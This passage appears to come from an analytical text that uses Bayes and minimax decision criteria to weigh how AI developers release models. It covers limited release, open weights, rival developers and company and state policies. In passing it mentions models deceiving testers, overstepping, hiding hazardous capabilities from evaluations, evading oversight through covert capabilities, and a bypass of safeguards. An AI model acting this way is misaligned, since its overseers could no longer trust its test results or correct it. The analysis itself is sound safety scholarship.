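The worst-case risks are 100 for full release, 0.8 for limited release and 1 for withholding, so a developer following minimax now chooses limited release. Under the Bayes criterion, limited release beats full release when the prior odds of hazard exceed 0.3/99.2, a probability of about 0.3%. It beats withholding when the odds are below 0.7/0.8, a probability of about 46.7%. Both criteria therefore favour limited release between these two probabilities.

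With only two actions, the criteria disagreed at every prior below 1%, where the Bayes criterion favoured release and minimax favoured withholding. The third option removes the disagreement between 0.3% and 1%. But it also creates a new one. Above 46.7%, a developer minimising the Bayes risk should withhold the model, while one following minimax still prefers the limited release and is now the less cautious of the two. (A developer willing to randomise could lower the worst-case risk from 0.8 to 0.53 by withholding the model one time in three.)

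These results depend on how well the developer can control access. If a limited release of a hazardous model caused a loss of 5 instead of 0.8, withholding would again be the minimax choice, because its worst-case loss is only 1. Limited release would still have the lowest Bayes risk for prior probabilities of hazard from 0.3% to 12.3%.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the programme, says that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and that defenders needed to act first.

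In the system card, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic states that its scaling policy did not require this restriction and that the overall risk of catastrophe remained low.

Unlike in the running example, Anthropic already knew that the model had the capability, and at a prior near 100% withholding has the lowest expected loss under the table above. But the table does not count the harm that defenders can prevent by using a hazardous model to repair software. If those repairs prevented one unit of harm, the loss from a limited release of a hazardous model would fall from 0.8 to −0.2. Limited release would then be better than withholding under both hypotheses, so no prior could justify withholding the model.

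Some evidence suggests that the repairs were substantial. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. But Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and patching the flaws had become the bottleneck, so the count doesn't measure how many were fixed. It also doesn't measure how much harm the repairs prevented, since nobody knows which flaws attackers would have found.

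On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public version, Fable 5, had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests, and that a small group of defenders received Claude Mythos 5 with some of them lifted.

### A head start for defenders

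In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically for this order of release. They model release as a game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first by choosing when each of the others gets its new model. It can release the model to both at once, give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or keep it from both (an "embargo").

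The defender and attacker then race over one or more software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can also reverse-engineer a shipped patch. Each step succeeds in a given week with a probability that depends on the player's AI model. A working exploit does one unit of damage per week, reduced by the share of users who have installed the patch. Landolt and colleagues solve the race backwards from the last week and find the release date that gives the laboratory the highest payoff. That payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week that the attacker, and hence the public, goes without the model.

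Landolt and colleagues obtained the weekly probabilities, which nobody has measured, from five simulated experts. They used the language model GPT-5.1 to simulate all five, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The simulated experts estimated the chance of success at each step using benchmark results and system cards for five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. The average estimate for writing an exploit rose from 14% a week with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model, to 26% with Mythos Preview. The average for testing a patch rose from 29% to 37%.

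Adding up the average waiting times for a single flaw shows why the order of access matters:

| Release policy | Attacker's exploit ready | Defender's patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo (both have Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Full release (both have Mythos Preview) | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Early access (only the defender has Mythos Preview) | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides have the same model, the attacker finishes first, and the better model widens the attacker's lead. Only early access puts the defender ahead. In the full game with two flaws, the best policy for Mythos Preview was to give defenders a 24-week head start. This reduced the share of weeks with an attack from 34% under full release to 27%.

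To test whether errors in the estimates could change the best policy, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of probabilities for each of the four steps from one model to the next, using the spread of the simulated experts' answers. Early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws, and most often for the step to Mythos Preview. These draws used one flaw instead of two, and the median lead for Mythos Preview was 12 weeks. The results therefore support early access much more firmly than they support any particular length of lead.

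The comparison with an embargo is less informative than it looks. If only the defender has the model for all 48 weeks, the laboratory loses exactly as much from delay as it would under an embargo, and the defender has better tools. Since nobody in the game leaks the model or misuses early access, an embargo could hardly have done better. In a real release, the comparison depends on the risk of leaks.

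The comparison with full release depends on the cost of delay. There were no public data on this cost, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values. They settled on 0.05 units per week, which is in the range where the best lead for an invented test case fell between zero and the maximum. A laboratory with a high enough cost of delay would release the model to everyone at once. For Mythos Preview, however, early access remained best at every cost they examined.

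Other assumptions bias the results in different directions. The defender can see the attacker's progress, which no real defender can. The attacker cares only about doing damage, not about the expense, which overstates the harm. The simulated experts all came from one language model, so their disagreements may understate the uncertainty. The game also omits rival laboratories and safeguards like those Anthropic put on Fable 5. Landolt and colleagues leave both to future work.

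### The value of waiting

Delay can also be worthwhile because the developer may learn something. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied projects that damage the environment, such as building on wild land. A planner who is unsure of the benefits of preserving the land can wait and still build later, but cannot use new information once the land is built on. Arrow and Fisher conclude that in important cases uncertainty reduces the net benefit of such a project. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in the same year.

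Suppose that in a few months the developer will know for certain whether its model is hazardous, and that keeping an acceptable model back for that long costs 0.2. The expected losses are then:

| Prior probability of hazard | Release now | Withhold for good | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

A developer who ignores the chance of learning more should release the model at any prior up to 1%. Taking that chance into account lowers the limit for immediate release to 0.2%. This assumes the developer would get perfect information, but the limit rises only to about 0.23% if the developer would learn just the results of the usual three campaigns.

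Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the extra value a delay has when information will arrive during it, compared with the same delay when none will. At a prior of 0.5%, a developer who delayed, learned nothing and then released the model would have an expected loss of 0.70. With the information, the expected loss is 0.20, so the quasi-option value is 0.50.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, correct a common mistake by pointing out that waiting can be the wrong choice even though quasi-option value is never negative. At a prior of 0.1%, the quasi-option value is 0.10 and the loss from delay is 0.20, so the developer should release the model now, even if nobody could ever recall it. Arrow and Fisher had likewise argued that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against the costs as usual.

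A committed Bayesian can accept this argument for caution because it uses only expected losses and requires no special dislike of risk or of uncertain priors. Minimax leads to the same choice in this example, since waiting has a worst-case risk of 0.2, so the two criteria agree at every prior above 0.2%.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry dealt with projects that are all-or-nothing or whose benefits grow in proportion to their size. A developer may instead choose how many users to admit. Later economists doubted that the result extends to such choices of degree. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it usually does and that the exceptions are rather special.

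A more serious limit is that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved, as the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis states in its chapter *Quasi-option value*. If a model has a capability that no testing campaign can reveal, six more months of the same campaigns would add 0.2 to the developer's loss without the developer learning anything about it.

Sometimes only acting produces the information. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. In such cases the prospect of learning strengthens the case for acting now, and how much one has to do depends on how quickly the information comes in. A limited release can serve the same purpose, because it shows how a model behaves in real work while few people have access. It provides more information about accidents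 than about misuse, though, because carefully chosen security teams will not use the model as criminals would.

Waiting can do permanent damage. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, analyse pollution that may ruin a lake for good unless someone acts in time, so intervening early keeps options open. Similarly, an embargo on an AI model would be the irreversible choice if attackers were about to exploit a security flaw that defenders could repair with the model.

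### Open weights and hosted access

The clearest irreversible action in AI is publishing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then copy the model, run it privately and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. With hosted access, the model stays on computers run by the developer or its cloud partners, and users send requests to it. The developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or shut the model off.

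Three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had to do the last of these. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Fortune (2026) reports that the government relaxed the controls about two weeks later. By 1 July the public could use Fable 5 again, with a new filter that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often. In the running example, this corresponds to accepting a higher loss under "acceptable" in exchange for a lower loss under "hazardous".

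Neither the withdrawal nor the new filter would have been possible with open weights. However, withdrawing a model only prevents harm that has not yet happened. It does not return stolen data or end an epidemic, and users keep what they have already learned from the model. Suppose the developer would notice serious misuse and withdraw a hazardous model after a fifth of the harm had occurred. The loss from hosting a hazardous model is then 20, and without tests the Bayes criterion permits hosted release at priors up to 4.8%, compared with 1.0% for open weights. Minimax still favours withholding in both cases, and would permit hosted release only if the developer could act before 1% of the harm had occurred.

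Hosted access has a larger advantage for harms that require continued use of the model. A developer might notice a wave of automated attacks within hours and cut off the accounts responsible. But a user who asks for help with a pathogen may need only a few conversations, and the harm would come months later, when withdrawing the model would achieve little.

Unlike hosted access, open weights let outside researchers study the model's internals and adapt it, and users do not depend on one company. If withholding the weights of an acceptable model carried a loss of 3 instead of 1, the threshold for publishing them would rise from 1.0% to 2.9%. A developer who is unsure can offer hosted access first and learn from it before deciding whether to publish the weights, which cannot be undone.

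### Rivals and marginal risk

Withholding a model may prevent less harm when other developers release theirs. Suppose that if the model is hazardous, a rival's model is hazardous too, and would cause a loss of 90 even if the developer withheld its own. Releasing both would bring the total loss to 100, so the marginal risk, the harm that the developer's release adds, is only 10. Without tests, the Bayes criterion permits release when 10p ≤ 1 − p, so the threshold rises from 1.0% to 1/11, or 9.1%.

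| Action | Loss if acceptable | Loss if hazardous | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Limited release | 0.3 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 0.8 |
| Withhold | 1 | 90 | 90 | 1 |

If the only options are releasing and withholding, minimax loss and minimax regret both favour withholding. They disagree once a limited release is also possible, as they did in the earlier example of unavoidable harm. Minimax loss still favours withholding, because its worst-case loss is 90 and that of the limited release is 90.8, but minimax regret favours the limited release. The two criteria would also disagree about full release if the rival's model were going to cause a loss of more than 99. Full release would then add less than 1 to the loss, so minimax regret would favour it and minimax loss would not.

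The argument for marginal reasoning is that a decision should depend on what it changes. A developer that withholds a model when the same capability is freely available gives up the model's benefits and protects almost nobody. If the developer is more careful than its rivals, withholding the model may also send users to less careful companies.

Anthropic used this reasoning in June when it objected to the government's order. It tested other models on the flaws that Fable 5 had identified once its safeguards were bypassed. Less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the one working exploit. This is a strong case of marginal reasoning because the alternatives were already in use and anyone could repeat the comparison. However, Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the comparison covered only what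 the bypass had produced so far.

The argument is much weaker when the rival model does not exist yet. If there is only a 50% chance that the rival will release its model, the expected marginal loss is 55, halfway between 10 and 100, and the threshold falls from 9.1% to 1.8%. A developer that wants to release can easily persuade itself that the chance is closer to 100%.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. It treated this as a deadline for defenders rather than a reason to release the model immediately. That seems the better inference, because delaying release may still prevent harm now, and repairs made in the meantime reduce the harm once other companies have similar models.

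### When every developer reasons this way

The main objection to marginal reasoning is that the rival can use it too. Suppose two developers have similar models that are either both hazardous or both acceptable. If the models are hazardous, releasing only one causes a loss of 90 units and releasing both causes a loss of 100. Each developer expects the other to release, so it treats 90 units as unavoidable and counts only 10 as its own. Together, the developers count only 20 of the 100 units of loss they cause.

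At a prior of 5%, which is below the 9.1% threshold, the expected losses to the public are:

| Who releases | Expected harm | Expected loss from withholding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both developers | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| One developer | 4.50 | 0.95 | 5.45 |
| Neither | 0 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

The public is best off if both developers withhold. But if one is certain to release, the other lowers the total from 5.45 to 5.00 by releasing as well. Each developer's arithmetic is correct, but each has treated the other's decision as fixed when both decisions are still open.

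The same table shows that marginal reasoning can also lead both developers to withhold. If one developer is certain to withhold, the other should too, because releasing would raise the total from 1.90 to 5.45. A developer that cares about the public's losses should release only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival will release. Credible assurances could therefore be enough to keep both models from being released. For example, each company could publicly promise to withhold as long as the other does, and outside inspectors could check that both comply.

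Assurances are not enough if the developers count only part of the harm. Suppose each counts a tenth of the harm but all of the loss from withholding an acceptable model. Each then calculates an expected loss of 0.45 from releasing alone and 0.95 from withholding, so it would release even if it were sure that the other would not. In that case, only a rule that binds both can produce the best outcome for the public. In June, Anthropic called for regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

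A regulator with authority over both companies would not need to predict what either will do. It would compare releasing both models with releasing neither. Without tests, it would permit release only if 100p ≤ 2(1 − p), which holds for priors up to about 2%. If a company outside its authority has already released a comparable model, the regulator faces the same marginal choice as a single developer.

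Open weights make that situation permanent. Two companies that host their models can still agree to withdraw them, which would prevent most of the later harm. Once one of them publishes its weights, the 90 units become unavoidable, and every later developer can correctly say that its own release adds little, though the first to publish cannot, because its release made the harm unavoidable.

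## Which criteria developers and regulators apply

The safety policies that AI developers publish set thresholds and describe the arguments a team has to make before release, without specifying Bayes risk or worst-case risk as the criterion. A reader can still infer something about the criterion from who has to prove what and what the company does when the proof fails.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company had not established that the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

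Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a capability threshold that a model would pass if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. For each notably more capable model, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having passed.

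Treating the model as hazardous resembles worst-case reasoning, but it still allowed Anthropic to release the model once the company had adopted a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level") and confirmed that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4. The ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from theft by criminals and other attackers without state backing.

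Suppose that in the running example such safeguards prevent 95% of the harm from a hazardous model. If the model is acceptable, they cost 0.05, because they sometimes block harmless requests. Leaving the tests out, the losses are:

| Action | Loss if acceptable | Loss if hazardous | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without the safeguards | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Release with the safeguards | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
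| Withhold | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the Bayes criterion, releasing the model with safeguards is best for any prior between about 0.05% and 16%. Under minimax, withholding the model is best unless the safeguards would prevent more than 99% of the harm. Anthropic's rule therefore wasn't minimax over all the available actions, unless the company was confident its safeguards were that effective. It looks more like a rough version of the Bayes criterion, applied to a precaution with little downside.

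The vagueness of "cannot rule out" also matters less when the company can add safeguards than when it can only release or withhold the model. In this example, the company should add the safeguards and release the model whether it puts the probability of hazard at 0.1% or 10%. At 40% it should withhold the model, but the rule does not distinguish that case from the other two.

The rule also depends on the safeguards running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The first row of the table applied to those chats. The added danger may have been small because contractors are a far smaller group than the public, but the company had less protection than its rule depends on.

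### The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

A rule of this kind becomes harder to use as models improve. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Once a company can no longer rule out a capability for any new model, the rule prescribes the same response for all of them, even if some are more dangerous than others.

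Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with a complete rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). After several smaller revisions, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

Anthropic says it rewrote its policy mainly because of a collective action problem. The earlier policy promised to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused to build protections while the rest went ahead without any, the least careful developers would determine the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It also says that fixed lists of required controls for future models had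 proved too rigid.

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether the company believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. This requirement is closer to the Bayes criterion than the old rule was, because it counts what people lose when a developer withholds a model. But the policy contains no table of losses, no probabilities, and no rule for how large the benefits must be for a given risk, so two executives could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

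The determination also isn't a test that each model has to pass at release. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model, but it does publish a separate analysis when it releases one significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

The policy has a special procedure for arguments from marginal risk. It applies if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, but relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. The report must then also cover:

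- how Anthropic's models and protections compare with those of its competitors, and how this affected the assessment
- the benefits of keeping its existing models or developing more advanced ones
- what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. These requirements help guard against self-serving arguments because the company must publish the absolute risk as well as the marginal one, but they do not limit how high the absolute risk may be.

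An appendix describes when competitors' behaviour would oblige Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

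Between these two situations, the policy allows Anthropic to pause but does not require it to. This seems too permissive. In the earlier example of two developers with a 5% prior, a developer that cared about the public's losses needed to be 89% sure that its rival would release before releasing its own model. Under the appendix, a developer that saw a 50% chance of its rival releasing would not have to wait.

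Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the industry. Before using AI that can automate research, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious employees with the highest level of access and account for possible manipulation of the evidence by AI systems. This standard is close to a worst-case criterion, at least with respect to attackers. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to meeting the standard unilaterally.

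### The August 2026 Risk Report and METR's reviews

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging safety research. The assessment covered the company's models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model.

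Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating partly with claims about averages. Anthropic claims that "expected harm" is low both from known misalignment and from severe, undiscovered misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Expected harm can be low even when misalignment is common. Anthropic has already seen its models misbehave, so it cannot argue that known misalignment is improbable. It argues instead that the resulting harm would be small and that the company would probably stop it in time.

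Other claims concern only probabilities. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade Anthropic's oversight unnoticed. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because a lack of observed sabotage is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed sabotage had it occurred.

An example with invented numbers shows why this dependence matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures, each with a 10% chance if the model lacks covert capabilities and a 50% chance if it has them. The chance of all three is then 0.1% in the first case and 12.5% in the second. If there is a 5% chance that the model has covert capabilities, the overall probability is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 12.5%, or about 0.72%. Averaging each failure's chance first, to 12%, and then multiplying the three averages would give only 0.17%. One limitation Anthropic lists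 is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

In METR's review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree as a best guess that the risk was low. They attribute this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they find the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and are not confident that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

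These two judgements are consistent because they apply different standards to the same evidence. In the running example, suppose that the prior probability of hazard is 2%, that a hazardous model has a 10% chance of hiding its capability from every campaign, and that all three campaigns fail to find a hazardous capability.

| Standard | Calculation | Result at L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over whether a hazardous model would hide | Posterior probability of hazard is 0.21% | Release, since 0.21% is below the limit of about 1% |
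| Worst case, in which a hazardous model hides | Strict rule releases it 72.9% of the time, for a frequentist risk of 72.9 | Withhold, since never releasing has a worst-case risk of 1 |

The evidence meets the first standard comfortably and falls far short of the second. More campaigns of the same kind would not change this.

METR's explanation for the low risk also affects how long its conclusion holds. The loss ratio L is small if a misaligned model could do little damage, but it rises as models become more capable, even if the evidence about their alignment stays the same. With a posterior of 0.21%, releasing stops being the better choice once L exceeds about 480. METR's pair of judgements is therefore more useful than the single word "low", because it shows that the average was good enough for the models of July 2026 but that the same evidence may not justify releasing their successors.

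METR has also examined Anthropic's claims about the risk that AI will automate research and dangerously accelerate progress. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, with much more access to private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A model can pass a capability threshold and still have low expected harm. Such a model should trigger a rule based on the threshold but may not trigger one based on expected harm.

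### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A "high" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a "critical" one could create new ways. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

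OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model with a high capability. A critical capability also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and advises the company's leadership, which decides.

The framework quantifies the size of the harm but not its probability, so nobody can use it to calculate whether a model may be released. A 1% chance of severe harm and a 0.001% chance might both count as sufficiently small. The criterion is a capability threshold followed by a judgement about safeguards, and that judgement could rest on average or worst-case risk.

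OpenAI has sometimes acted before establishing that a model had a capability. When it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as having a high biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. As with Claude Opus 4, the company strengthened safeguards rather than withholding the system. In 2026, because OpenAI could not rule out a critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, the model underwent more tests and then a staged release.

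OpenAI's framework also has a clause on marginal risk, which lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a system with a high capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's in that it applies only after a rival's release, so OpenAI cannot justify a release by predicting what a rival will do.

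### The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of the deception and overstepping that its testers had observed. The thresholds in the 2025 framework concern a model's capabilities rather than tendencies like these, so they alone do not explain the decision.

The case cannot show whether OpenAI uses average or worst-case risk as its criterion, because bad test results usually lead to the same decision under both. In the running example, two successful campaigns out of three raise a prior of 2% to a posterior of about 15.5%. A developer should then withhold the model whether it minimises the Bayes risk or follows the strict rule, which is the minimax choice.

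OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after confirming a dangerous capability but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour. It may have decided differently because a company can restrict a hacking capability to a small group of trusted users, whereas a tendency to deceive affects those users too. Users also lost little when OpenAI withheld the newer model, as discussed earlier.

Withholding a model because of observed faults is the easiest kind of caution to justify, but it provides little protection against a model that behaves well only during tests. A policy for that danger would have to state what OpenAI does when the test results look good but the tests might have missed something. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra gives no evidence of what OpenAI would do in that case.

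### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protective measures. Evaluators also set alert thresholds, which a model should reach before the critical level. An alert threshold resembles the strict rule because it produces more false alarms but fewer missed hazards. The company can adjust this trade-off by moving the alert threshold closer to or further from the critical level.

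If a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, a documented argument that its protective measures have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A governance body within the company has to accept the argument before a general release. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind gives no number for an acceptable risk.

In a safety case, a company could argue from averages, for example that few users would try to misuse the model and that most attempts would fail. It could also argue that even a skilled and determined attacker would fail. The framework permits either, so readers would have to check each safety case to see which standard the company applied.

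The February 2025 version of the framework also warned that the company's adoption of these protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies allow their rivals' behaviour to affect their own precautions. Anthropic's policy gives the most detail on what the company must disclose when that happens, and OpenAI's is the clearest about what a rival must have done before OpenAI changes its precautions.

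### Anthropic's pause in general releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. The specific reason was that the classifiers that block dangerous requests were, Amodei wrote, "not yet at the standard" the company believes more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

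News reports differ on what a second delay, of at least six weeks, applies to. Johnson says it applies to the release of the latest model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, say it applies to the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Rojas quotes Amodei on pretraining, so this version is probably right. The extra time is for improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and the company moved more than 100 technical employees to projects that included alignment.

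The pause in releases therefore depended on the quality of the safeguards, not on a new estimate of how likely the model was to be hazardous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers can change the chance of disaster by how they build and protect their models, and so rejects comparing AI development to a roll of dice with fixed odds. In the running example, better alignment lowers the prior probability that the next model is hazardous, and better safeguards lower the loss from releasing a hazardous one.

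Suppose that the present safeguards leave a loss of 5 if the model is hazardous, as in the table for Claude Opus 4. A delay would reduce this to 0.8 and add 0.1 to the loss if the model is acceptable:

| Action | Loss if acceptable | Loss if hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now with the present safeguards | 0.05 | 5 |
| Improve the safeguards, then release | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Withhold for good | 1 | 0 |

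The delay has a lower expected loss than immediate release if the prior is above about 2.3%. It is also the minimax choice, since its largest loss is 0.8, compared with 5 and 1 for the other two options. A temporary pause to fix a known weakness is easy to defend under both criteria if the improvement is real. In his explanation, Amodei does not say how good the classifiers must become, so an outsider cannot tell when the pause should end.

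Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He wants legislation that would slow the most advanced developers together. According to Johnson, Amodei suggests that a federal centre could decide when training should pause. This would address the problem that each company treats its rivals' releases as inevitable, but the centre would still need a criterion for deciding.

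### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to define tiers for each serious risk in advance. They must base the tiers on the model's capabilities, and may add other measures, such as estimates of the risk. They must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, and they must leave a safety margin for uncertainty about the risks and the protective measures.

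The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for a risk threshold with a safety margin. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is consistent with using Bayes risk, but neither text prescribes a formula or a maximum acceptable risk. The developer chooses the risk tiers and the margin, subject to review by the European Commission's AI Office.

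A margin can change a decision even when the developer uses the Bayes criterion. In the running example, a developer with a prior of 5% would release the model after one successful campaign out of three, because the posterior of about 0.6% is below the limit of 1%. If the developer lowered the limit to 0.5% to allow for errors in the elicitation rates, it would withhold the model. Choosing the size of the margin raises the same difficulties as choosing a set of priors.

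### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it reviews the adequacy of those measures when deciding whether to release a model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

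The words "foreseeable and material" exclude far-fetched dangers, much as Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic does for a worst-case rule. But SB 53 sets no maximum probability and does not prohibit release above any level of risk. It requires developers to have thresholds but does not set them. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks its own framework. These penalties make published promises more credible but also give companies a reason to word them vaguely.

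A company's best-known policy may not be the one it uses to comply with the law. Anthropic notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and that the company addresses statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate documents.

New York's RAISE Act came much closer to prescribing a criterion. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires safety frameworks and incident reports but does not set a standard for release.

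One well-known account of "unreasonable risk" in American negligence law uses expected harm. In a 1947 case about a sunken barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. In the running example without tests, the burden of withholding is 1 − p and the expected harm of releasing is 100p, so releasing is unreasonable at any prior above about 1%, the Bayes threshold. Courts do not always apply Hand's formula, and a court judging an AI release would have had to estimate p and L from the same disputed evidence developers now have. Still, the original text would have let someone other than the developer decide whether a release was justified. None of the three legal texts, as they now stand, requires a developer to show that a model is safe under the worst plausible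 hypothesis.

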